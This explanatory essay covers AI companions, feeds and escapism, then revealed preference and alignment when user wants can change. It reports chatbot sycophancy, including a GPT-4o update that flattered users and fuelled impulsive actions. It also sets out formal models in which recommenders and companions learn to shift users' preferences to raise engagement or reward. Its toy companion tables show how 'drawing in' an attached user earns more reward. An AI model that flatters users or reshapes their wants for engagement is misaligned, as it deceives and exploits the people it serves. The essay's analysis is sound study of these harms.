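# When an AI that serves people's wish to escape is aligned, and when it exploits them

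## Escape, and the AI systems that supply it

Escape means using an activity to get away for a time from one's circumstances, feelings or thoughts about oneself. People have long done this with novels, sport, television and drink, and many now do it with AI. An AI companion is a conversational AI that somebody uses as a friend, a partner or a role-play character, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. A recommender is a system that chooses which items a person sees next, usually by predicting what will hold attention. TikTok and Instagram use recommenders for their short-video feeds.

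AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. If a chatbot gives a lonely person a good evening and the person returns the next evening, the return could mean that the system is succeeding by that standard. But these systems also influence what people do, so it could mean that the chatbot has shaped what the person wants, to the advantage of the company that runs it. Usage figures alone aren't enough to tell which is true. One also has to know where the want came from and whether the person is better off for acting on it.

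### How many people use them

Estimates vary with the definition. In *Me, myself and AI*, Muldoon and Mullally (2025) counted only apps designed to simulate an ongoing relationship, often with a human-like avatar, an adjustable personality and a long-term memory. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. They estimated from October 2025 usage data that such apps had 68 million monthly and 16 million daily users in the English-language market. The number of people is probably a little lower, since some use several apps.

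Most AI companionship seems to happen outside products designed for it, though. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a four-week trial of companion-like AI. Over the previous year, 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Most of these people had used a general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT (68%), and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. That is a good reason to define a companion by its use. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, also do this, defining AI companionship as a sustained and emotionally significant engagement with a conversational agent on any platform.

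*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey that Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center ran in May 2026, found that 27% of American adult internet users had used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes. That figure needs care, because the purposes include asking for personal advice and amusing oneself as well as romantic chat and company when lonely. Within the 27%, one in five had turned to AI when lonely, 17% had used it for role-play and 9% for romantic chat. By that measure, about one in twenty adult internet users goes to a chatbot out of loneliness. The share is about one in ten based on another question in the survey, where 38% of the same group agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone.

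The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and published the results in November 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% used AI as a companion and 72% spent time online scrolling short-form content. Six in ten often or always scrolled when they felt lonely. Those who scrolled to cope rated it about as helpful as others rated seeing people in person. Around 93% of respondents reported at least one strong in-person friendship. Respondents with AI companions reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

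### How the businesses earn money

Most feeds are free to use. The companies that run them sell advertising, so an extra half hour of scrolling gives them more ad space to sell. Companion apps more often follow a "freemium" model, in which anyone can start talking for free and the company charges for additional features. Muldoon and Mullally note that these features include intimate and sexual conversation. Companies can also make money from user data. Muldoon and Mullally cite a 2024 review of eleven companion apps by the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit, which found that over 90% sold user data to third parties.

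These business models reward slightly different things. A feed funded by advertising earns more the longer people use it. A companion app with a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra from a subscriber's fourth hour of the evening, and that hour adds to the computing bill. The company earns more when subscribers don't cancel, and when free users come to care enough about a character to pay. Still, time and attachment probably rise together. Character.AI said in 2023 that its active users spent up to two hours a day with their companions. Muldoon and Mullally compare this with roughly 30 minutes a day for users of Facebook and X.

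### Sam's evenings

Sam, a hypothetical user, has moved to a new city for night work and knows nobody there. On free evenings, Sam and an AI companion continue a long role-play about the crew of a cargo ship, and afterwards Sam watches a video feed until bed.

The companies behind the two apps have a record of Sam opening them, staying, and coming back. From it they can infer Sam's *revealed preference*, meaning what others take a person to want based on what the person chooses or keeps doing. Sam's *stated preference* is what Sam says when asked. The two can differ. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 59% of companion users said they would rather have a conversation with friends or family and 11% said with AI, though all of them had used AI for some personal purpose. People can answer this way without being confused or dishonest. Sam, for example, could prefer to talk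 to a friend but still choose the chatbot on a Tuesday when no friend is available.

Neither the record nor the answer settles what Sam would want after thinking it over. An *endorsed want* is one that the person would stand by on reflection, knowing how it arose and what they give up for it. Endorsed wants are hard to observe because most people never do this reflection. Some try, including the fifth of companion users in the same survey who had used AI to assess whether their AI use was healthy or dependent.

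An *induced want* is one that the system's own conduct created or strengthened. The term does not imply wrongdoing. A child whose teacher plays her Bach every week may come to want Bach and be glad of it at forty. The teacher induced that want, and the pupil endorses it. If the navigator in Sam's story talks about the stars until Sam buys a telescope, and Sam is still pleased with it a year later, the companion has done much the same as the teacher. But if the app's evening notifications have left Sam with an urge to check the phone on every break, and Sam would gladly be rid of that urge, they have induced a want that Sam does not endorse.

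*Exploitation* here means gaining from a person's want or weakness at that person's expense. A company that collects Sam's subscription while the role-play improves Sam's life gains from Sam's loneliness, but not at Sam's expense, so it isn't exploiting Sam. A hobbyist's free chatbot that ruins Sam's sleep harms Sam, but this isn't exploitation either, because nobody profits. A company can also exploit a want it didn't create, such as Sam's loneliness, which came with the move, even if the company never added to it.

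### Two motives for escape

Whether an evening of escape is good for Sam depends partly on why Sam wants it. The psychologist Roy Baumeister argued about three decades ago that people find constant self-awareness a burden and take up absorbing activities to relieve it. The psychologist Frode Stenseng and his colleagues later divided this wish for relief into two motives. A person may take up an activity to keep unwelcome thoughts and feelings away, which they called *self-suppression*, or for the good experiences it brings, which they called *self-expansion*. The person becomes absorbed either way, so an onlooker would have trouble telling which motive the person had.

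Stenseng's questionnaire gets at the difference by asking people how far they agree with statements about what they do during the activity. "I open up for experiences that enrich my life" counts towards self-expansion, and "I try to suppress my problems" towards self-suppression. Stenseng, Steinsholt and colleagues (2023), in *Running to get “lost”?*, gave it to 227 recreational runners, along with a standard measure of life satisfaction and a scale of exercise dependence, which covers things like withdrawal and an inability to cut down. The correlation with life satisfaction was +0.17 for self-expansion and −0.38 for self-suppression. (Correlations run from −1 to +1; squaring them shows that self-expansion accounts for about 3% of the variation in life satisfaction, and self-suppression for about 14%.)

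So the harmful side of the distinction has better support than the beneficial side. Self-expansion was also associated with exercise dependence (0.34), though less strongly than self-suppression was (a little over 0.5). Runners who scored high on one motive tended, if anything, to score slightly higher on the other (a correlation of 0.22), so the motives don't divide people into two types.

In the same data, weekly hours of running had almost no relation to life satisfaction (−0.04), which makes it hard to judge escape by time spent alone. Hours were, however, related to dependence (0.47).

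An earlier paper from Stenseng's group, *Are There Two Types of Escapism?*, covers activities closer to Sam's evenings than running is. It reports on one sample of gamers and another of people who stream films and series. Among the gamers, self-expansion was associated with good psychological outcomes, while self-suppression overlapped heavily with symptoms of gaming disorder. Among the viewers, those high in self-expansion reported more positive feelings and a habit of tackling problems directly, while those high in self-suppression reported more negative feelings and a habit of avoiding problems.

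All these findings are correlations, and the running study measured its participants only once. Unhappy people have more to suppress, so low life satisfaction probably leads to self-suppression as well as resulting from it. None of the samples consisted of people using AI companions, so applying the model to Sam is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because an interactive story resembles a game and a video feed resembles streaming.

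What happens after the activity may matter as much as the motive for it. In *Post-gaming return to reality*, Strojny and Strojny (2026) asked two samples of gamers, 259 and 193 people, how easily they returned to the rest of life after playing. The questionnaire included "I gladly switch to other activities" and, scored in reverse, "I immediately start wondering when I will be able to play again". Gamers who returned more easily had more vitality and fewer symptoms of gaming disorder, even after Strojny and Strojny controlled for Stenseng's two motives. The link with gaming disorder is close to circular, since difficulty in leaving a game behind is nearly a symptom of the disorder, though the study found the two strongly related but statistically distinct. The link with vitality is more informative, because vitality isn't defined by how easily people leave a game behind.

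On this account, Sam could spend two hours with the same ship's crew on two evenings and be doing different things. On the first evening, Sam wants to find out what happens in the next port, and goes to bed afterwards. On the second, Sam opens the app to avoid thinking that the move was a mistake, closes it, has the thought anyway, and opens the app again. The usage record might show little difference between the evenings except the second visit.

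Some use of AI companions isn't escape, because it is closer to facing a thought than to suppressing it. One person Eom and Renner interviewed described being awake at two in the morning with a worry too repetitive to take to friends, and talking it through with the AI until it passed.

### What people who feel addicted describe

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit users who described their own chatbot use as addictive. They collected 794 posts and comments written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. They kept the 334 from 14 forums that contained such descriptions and sorted them by theme. They use "genie" to describe what these accounts had in common, which is that a chatbot lets users get exactly what they want, on any subject, with almost no effort.

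They found three patterns. The most common, with 125 entries, was *escapist role-play*, in which people sink into fictional worlds and come to prefer them to their own lives. One user described a perfect fantasy world that had no problems and that they fully controlled. In 22 of these entries, people mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which is excessive fantasising that interferes with daily life, and some said they had struggled with it long before they used a chatbot. Another 86 entries described a *pseudosocial companion*, a chatbot to which the user had formed a strong emotional attachment, often as a romantic partner. One person recalled crying over the time they had spent on something imaginary, continuing because it felt good, and ending up lonely again. The least common pattern, with 13 entries, was the *epistemic rabbit hole*, in which people are drawn in by the next question and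 its answer. The remaining 110 entries had no clear type.

The patterns overlap. When somebody was attached to a character but wrote mainly about the plot, Shen and colleagues counted the entry as role-play. If Sam wrote such a post about the cargo ship, it would count as role-play too. Symptoms differed somewhat between the patterns. Among entries that mentioned any symptom, 66% of the role-players described chatbot use that dominated their thoughts, compared with 47% of those with a pseudosocial companion. Those with a companion more often had trouble managing their emotions (36% compared with 17%).

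These accounts are good evidence that such experiences occur and of what they are like, but not of how common they are. Everyone in the sample believed they had a problem, because the researchers excluded entries from people who only discussed addiction in general. Someone who role-played every evening for a month, enjoyed it and then lost interest had no reason to post. For the same reason, the counts of 125 and 86 don't show that role-play is more addictive than companionship. They may only reflect which forums were busy. The posts also don't establish cause. A daydreamer who blames the chatbot may be right, or may have found another outlet for the same habit.

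Eom and Renner also recruited from Reddit, but from forums for people interested in AI companions, including r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Their 20 interviewees sound quite different, describing relief from distress, being heard, and saying things without fear of judgement. One, recently divorced, dealt with over a hundred people a day at work but missed having a deeper conversation. This sample probably leans towards people who like their companions about as much as the other leans towards people who regret them. Even so, not all the interviewees described a growing dependence. Some used their companions more over time, while others kept their use steady or stopped.

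## What a system learns from the choices people make

The Reddit users and interviewees in those studies explained their use of chatbots in their own words. Companies instead train and adjust their systems mostly on usage records. This makes sense if people's choices show what they want.

### The assumption that choice reveals preference

Economists have worked with a version of this assumption since Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938. In its simplest form, a person who picks X when Y was also available considers X at least as good as Y. To build a ranking from many such choices, an economist needs them to be consistent. The usual minimum is the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which rules out choosing X over Y on one occasion and Y over X on another when both are available each time. Sam would break the axiom by picking a role-play over a film, then picking the film when a podcast is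 added to the same two options.

Sensible people sometimes break the rule that a new option shouldn't change someone's choice between the existing ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home, but on the next visit leaves in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor has learned something about the friend from the extra option.

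Consistency also isn't enough to make a choice good for the chooser. Sam could open the video feed every night at eleven and regret it every morning. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, separate revealed preferences from *normative preferences*, which represent a person's actual interests. They think the two coincide when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. They argue that the two are more likely to differ when people passively accept a default, when the options are complex, when people have little experience of the results, when somebody is marketing the option to them, or when drawbacks and benefits arrive at different times. Present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to what happens now, matters most in the last case. Defaults can have very large effects. At four companies they discuss, 25% to 43% of employees had joined the retirement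 savings plan six months after being hired if they had to sign up. When the company enrolled them unless they opted out, 86% to 96% were in the plan.

A night of scrolling meets several of these conditions. With autoplay, the next video starts unless Sam stops it. A company picks the video, and Sam enjoys it now but will be tired tomorrow. But Sam has plenty of experience with feeds, which is a reason to take Sam's choice more seriously than a new employee's choice of pension.

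The assumption is attractive because it respects people's own judgment about whether a story about a cargo ship is a worthy way to spend an evening. If the company removed the role-play because its staff thought Sam should join a club instead, they would be replacing Sam's idea of a good life with their own. Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech*, argue that technology companies rely on revealed preference without saying so. When YouTube treats viewing time as its goal, they write, it assumes that people want to spend that time on videos and that what they want is best for them. They add that this belief is convenient for a company whose income depends on viewing time.

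### How behaviour becomes a training target

A recommender needs a number to maximise, but nobody can directly measure how much Sam values a video. So engineers train a model to predict what Sam will do with each video, combine the predictions into a score, and show the highest-scoring videos first. What Sam does next becomes new training data. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes two real cases. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. According to a December 2021 report, TikTok's ranking used predictions of how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

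Companies also use behaviour to choose between versions of a product. In an *A/B test*, a company gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares, for example, how long their sessions last or how many of them return. The winning version then goes to everyone, so these tests favour whatever keeps people using the product, even if no model is trained on session length. Daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success for ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation.

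These signals carry different information. People click before they have seen the item, so a click mostly reflects what they expect. Watch time reflects attention while the item is playing. People decide whether to return after they have had time to regret the last visit, but they may also return out of habit. A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference because people give it on purpose, but it usually concerns one reply they have just read.

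### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a company that sincerely wants to make its users happy but can only see what they do. The paper compares the company to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

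The user in their model has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. After each item in a feed, the impulsive self reacts first. If the item appealed to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing how sessions tend to go. Four quantities describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberate self, for as long as that self is still interested.
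- *W* is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

A session has two stages. While the deliberate self is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. After that, the user would like to leave but can't until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which brings nothing and costs *W*. Adding the stages together gives:

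Expected number of items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected value is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose that for Sam's video feed *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9. With no moreishness, Sam watches ten videos on average and gains half a unit from each, so the session is worth 5 units. The table shows what happens as the company makes the feed more moreish. In the third column, nothing else changes. In the fourth, the more gripping videos are also better, so *v* rises by 0.4 times *p*.

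| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos per session | Value to Sam if only *p* changes | Value to Sam if *v* also rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | Sam stays away | Sam stays away |

In the third column, raising *p* to 0.8 makes Sam watch 40% more and get a fifth of the value. If the company raises *p* much further, Sam abruptly quits after a long period of rising engagement. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement is highest exactly where the value to the user is zero.

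In the fourth column, value at first rises along with engagement, which is a reason not to treat moreishness as bad in itself. A longer session can even be entirely to Sam's benefit. If *p* stayed at 0 and a wider range of videos raised *q* to 13/14, Sam would watch 14 videos and the session would be worth 7. So a session of 14 videos could be worth 1, 4.2 or 7 to Sam, and the company couldn't tell which from the length.

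Users end up worse off in the model even though it includes no profit motive, so a company can harm its users without meaning to. A company that sells advertising would also earn money from the four extra videos, so it would have little reason to investigate.

How far this applies to real feeds depends on some strong assumptions. The model treats the deliberate self's judgment as correct and gives no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment. It also assumes that users know how their sessions will go, so they never open the app expecting to end up worse off. Someone who underestimates the pull of the feed could do worse than anyone in the model. Unlike models of addiction, it assumes that past use doesn't change what people want later. The model is best read as a proof that engagement and value can diverge, but it doesn't show how often they do.

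### Twitter's ranking against what users said

Milli and colleagues tested this on 806 American Twitter users, whom they recruited over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order. For each one, they reported how its author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

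Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so it was clearly better by revealed preference. But participants rated its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread), which makes it barely better by stated preference. They rated the political tweets it picked 0.18 standard deviations lower.

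The ranking also showed readers tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the readers' political opponents (0.24). Readers felt angrier (0.27) as well as slightly happier (0.12). These results didn't support Milli and colleagues' expectation that readers would come away less angry. They had expected this because platforms test their rankings for whether people return, and they assumed that good moods bring people back.

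The researchers then ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted more like them. The top ten were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's selection, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore shield them from disagreement.

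The design is strong because the same people judged both sets of tweets. But the study covers a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. For Sam, who uses a feed to get away from things, the overall result is probably more relevant than the political one. It suggests that what people engage with is only weakly related to what they say they want, rather than opposed to it. The study also asked about individual tweets, not the length of a session. Sam might welcome each of the first ten videos and still regret watching more, which is the problem Kleinberg and his co-authors describe.

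### Why chatbots learn to flatter

A chatbot's developers start with a model that has learned to predict text, and fine-tune it on examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals can reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

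A rating of one reply doesn't reflect what happens to the person afterwards. Suppose Sam writes that some old friends haven't called and must never have cared. One reply might agree and say Sam deserves better, while another might ask whether Sam has called them. The first probably feels nicer, and if Sam gives it a thumbs-up, training will favour replies like it, regardless of whether Sam later loses touch with those friends.

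Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for agreement where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. By that definition, a companion that goes along with Sam's plot twists aboard the cargo ship isn't being sycophantic.

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in late April 2025, when the service had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal,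 which had been holding sycophancy in check. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The Decoder adds that the version won the A/B tests because people came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. Return visits and ratings both favoured the update, so checking one against the other would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI described its diagnosis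 as an early assessment, and because it had made several changes at once, its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a chatbot agree more with users' false beliefs. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of replies, fit a *reward model* that predicts which reply people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to give replies with a high predicted reward, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour. In an idealised version of this, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the reward and *β* is how strongly training favours high-reward replies, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Agreement with false beliefs grows if agreeing replies have a higher average e^(*βr*)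 than correcting ones.

This can turn a slight tendency into a strong one. Suppose a chatbot starts by agreeing with a false belief in 30% of its replies, and every reply that agrees earns 0.2 more reward than every reply that corrects the belief. If *β* is 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, and the chatbot then agrees 54% of the time. If *β* is 10, it agrees 76% of the time. A chatbot that almost never agreed with false beliefs before training would hardly change.

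People's ratings lean slightly towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta graded how agreeable replies were in three collections of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in an Anthropic collection that used crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which used annotators from five countries. Often the more agreeable reply was also the right one, because the user's claim was true.

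The results were less reassuring for claims about morality or relationships that the researchers' grader judged invalid, where the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters may pick the reply they personally like, while Community Alignment annotators may think more about values. If they are right, Sam could teach a system quite different things depending on how the company asks for feedback, and a thumbs-up button in the middle of a conversation is much more like the Arena than like Community Alignment.

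Other recent work attributes less of models' sycophancy to users. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example replies but before preference training, the models were on average about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy can also come from the "teacher" models that developers use to write replies for preference training. The more the two teachers differed in how often they agreed sycophantically, the greater the effect on the model that learned from them, even when the training data were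 neutral.

These findings don't contradict OpenAI's account, since the models Yang and colleagues studied learned from published datasets and not from ratings by ChatGPT's users. But they weaken a company's defence that it only gave people what they chose, because some of the flattery comes from training material that developers selected.

A good companion is warm, but it is hard to train a model to be warm without also training it to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a finding by Ibrahim and others that training models for warmth can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. In their own experiment, they trained a small model with an AI judge that rewarded qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the judge de-emphasized them. This effect is modest, and they had picked qualities likely to produce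 it. They found a larger effect, about 7 points across 14 models, when they placed a matching profile of the user just before the user's message. This matters for companion apps because they have long-term memory.

### What people say can mislead too

Given these problems, a company might decide to ignore behaviour and ask people what they want. Defenders of revealed preference can reply that survey answers are weaker evidence than choices, because people give up an hour to watch videos but nothing to say they would rather read history. Some of the 59% of companion users who said they would rather talk to friends or family may have given the respectable answer. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that people may report their preferences inaccurately, and that the wording of a question can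 influence the answer. Sgarro and Ramachandran, who criticise engagement metrics, don't trust satisfaction surveys much either. They argue that companies ask for feedback so often that people don't necessarily reflect before giving it.

People may also be ashamed of pleasures they value. Suppose Sam loves the slow romance between the ship's cook and its navigator, and finds it a comfort after a night shift, but tells a survey that it's a waste of time because adults shouldn't enjoy such things. A company that acted on the survey would take away something good. Ashton and Franklin describe a guilty pleasure as something a person likes but wishes they didn't like, and they note that having one doesn't imply wanting to be rid of it. This is also a problem for the two-selves model, because if Sam's deliberate self undervalues the videos out of embarrassment, the table overstates how much value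 is lost.

Some writers defend revealed preference only as a method for studying choices. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) argues that economists can treat preferences as patterns in behaviour, provided they take some account of people's beliefs when describing the options. A company could accept this argument, predict perfectly how Sam will spend each evening, and still not know whether those evenings were good for Sam.

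How much a choice reveals also depends on how Sam came to make it. If Sam turns off autoplay and notifications, stays away for two weeks, and then picks the role-play again on a free afternoon when other activities are available, that is fairly good evidence that Sam values it. It is much better evidence than Sam watching one more video at one in the morning, and probably better than an embarrassed answer to a survey.

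## How a system can gain by changing what people want

A system can partly shape even a considered choice. Earlier months of role-play may be the reason Sam still chooses it on a free afternoon. When using a system changes what a person wants, researchers call the change a *preference shift*. A system can therefore raise its score either by giving Sam more of what Sam already wants or by moving Sam towards wants that are easier to satisfy.

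A system can learn to change what people want without anyone intending it. Suppose engineers train a feed to maximise viewing time over a month. Sam likes sailing documentaries, watches one and goes to bed. People who follow celebrity feuds watch for an hour, because there is always another clip. If the feed mixes in some feud clips, Sam skips most of them and viewing time drops for a few days. Then Sam starts to care who said what, and viewing time climbs. Training makes that sequence of videos more common simply because more viewing followed it. Engineers looking at the monthly totals would see an improvement.

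*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) showed the effect in a simulation of media recommendation. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that finds by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward, learned to make recommendations that changed the simulated users' preferences.

### A model in which wants can change

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a model called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving between states, and a reward function that gives each step a value. The reward function never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that restriction. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

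- *S* is the set of states the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of *cognitive states* the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the AI.
- *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ) is the probability of the next state of the world and of the person, given the current ones and the AI's action.
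- *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θ) is the value that a person in cognitive state θ puts on a step.

The important part is *T*, because the AI's action now affects θ as well as the world.

A small example shows what follows. Each evening, Sam's companion either draws Sam in, by ending the scene on a cliffhanger and asking Sam to stay, or lets Sam go at a good stopping point. Drawing Sam in leads to an attached state the next evening, and letting Sam go leads to the ordinary state. The numbers are invented:

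| Sam's state that evening | Value of being drawn in | Value of being let go |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −4 | +3 |
| Attached | +8 | −2 |

Suppose Sam starts in the ordinary state. If the companion lets Sam go every evening, Sam's total over the five evenings is 5 × 3 = 15. If it always draws Sam in, the first evening is worth −4 and the other four are worth 8 each, for a total of 28, which is the highest possible total.

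These totals use *real-time reward*, which values each step according to the person's cognitive state at that step:

Real-time reward = Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₜ)

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning implicitly maximise this, because they count each click when it happens. It sounds reasonable, since the person living through an evening seems the right one to judge it. But the 28 combines one evening judged by the ordinary Sam with four judged by the attached Sam, whom the companion produced. If a single Sam judges all five evenings, the totals look very different:

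| Policy | Ordinary Sam's total | Attached Sam's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always draw in | −20 | 40 |
| Always let go | 15 | −10 |

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Sam's case is ambiguous because the ordinary Sam's best policy is the attached Sam's worst. The model already assumes complete knowledge of what each Sam wants, so more data wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, and somebody has to decide which Sam's judgement counts.

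One answer is to stick with the person's values at the start:

Initial reward = Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θ₀)

Developers come close to this when they train an AI against a reward model that they fit only once to a person's judgements. If Sam begins in the ordinary state, the companion lets Sam go every evening. But if the developers collect their data while Sam is attached, the companion always draws Sam in. If Sam then went on holiday, returned in the ordinary state and wanted shorter evenings, the companion would still draw Sam back in, because it would score evenings by the values Sam had when attached. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Updating the reward model regularly may not prevent it, since Sam, once attached, would keep asking for more of the same.

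### How far ahead the system plans

The companion's best policy also depends on how many evenings count towards its score. Letting go wins by 6 to 4 over two evenings, but drawing in wins by 12 to 9 over three, because the companion then has time to make up for the unpleasant first evening.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which the person has two possible reward functions and cannot return to the original after the AI changes it. If the long-run average of real-time reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, then an AI that plans far enough ahead does best by influencing the person. Sam's attachment is reversible, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, but the reasoning is the same. An attached Sam who is drawn in yields a reward of 8 an evening and an ordinary Sam at most 3, so the extra reward eventually outweighs a one-off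 loss.

Making systems short-sighted is only a partial solution, though. A companion that considered only tonight would let the ordinary Sam go, but would draw in an attached Sam every evening. Short-sighted systems also miss harms that take time to affect the score. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes people trust the feed less later, so a recommender with a longer horizon may avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

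### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned AI should maximise when wants can change. Several of them need a baseline, which is how the person's values would have developed if the AI had done nothing. In Sam's case, letting go can count as doing nothing. The table shows what a companion would then do over five evenings.

| Notion | How it values each evening | If Sam starts ordinary | If Sam starts attached |
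|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By Sam's values that evening | Draws in | Draws in |
| Final reward | By Sam's values at the end | Draws in | Draws in |
| Initial reward | By Sam's values at the start | Lets go | Draws in |
| Natural shifts reward | By the values Sam would have had that evening without the AI's influence | Lets go | Draws in once, then lets go |
| Constrained real-time reward | By Sam's values that evening, with a ban on changing how they develop | Lets go | Lets go |
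| Myopic reward | By Sam's values that evening, ignoring later ones | Lets go | Draws in |
| Privileged reward | By one set of values that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | By every set of values, none of which may rate the result worse than doing nothing | Lets go | Lets go |

Final reward has some appeal because people often judge things better in hindsight, but it gives an AI even more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does. It favours drawing Sam in over a single evening, because he would value that evening at 8 if he became attached and at 3 if he was let go. Standard training on human feedback resembles final reward because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

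Initial reward has a problem besides lock-in. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that scores outcomes by his initial values pushes him to become one. He hates the life and loses his ambition, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still uses his old values. Natural shifts reward fails in the same way here, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the AI had left him alone. Natural shifts reward also doesn't reward the AI for helping people develop better values than they would have reached by themselves.

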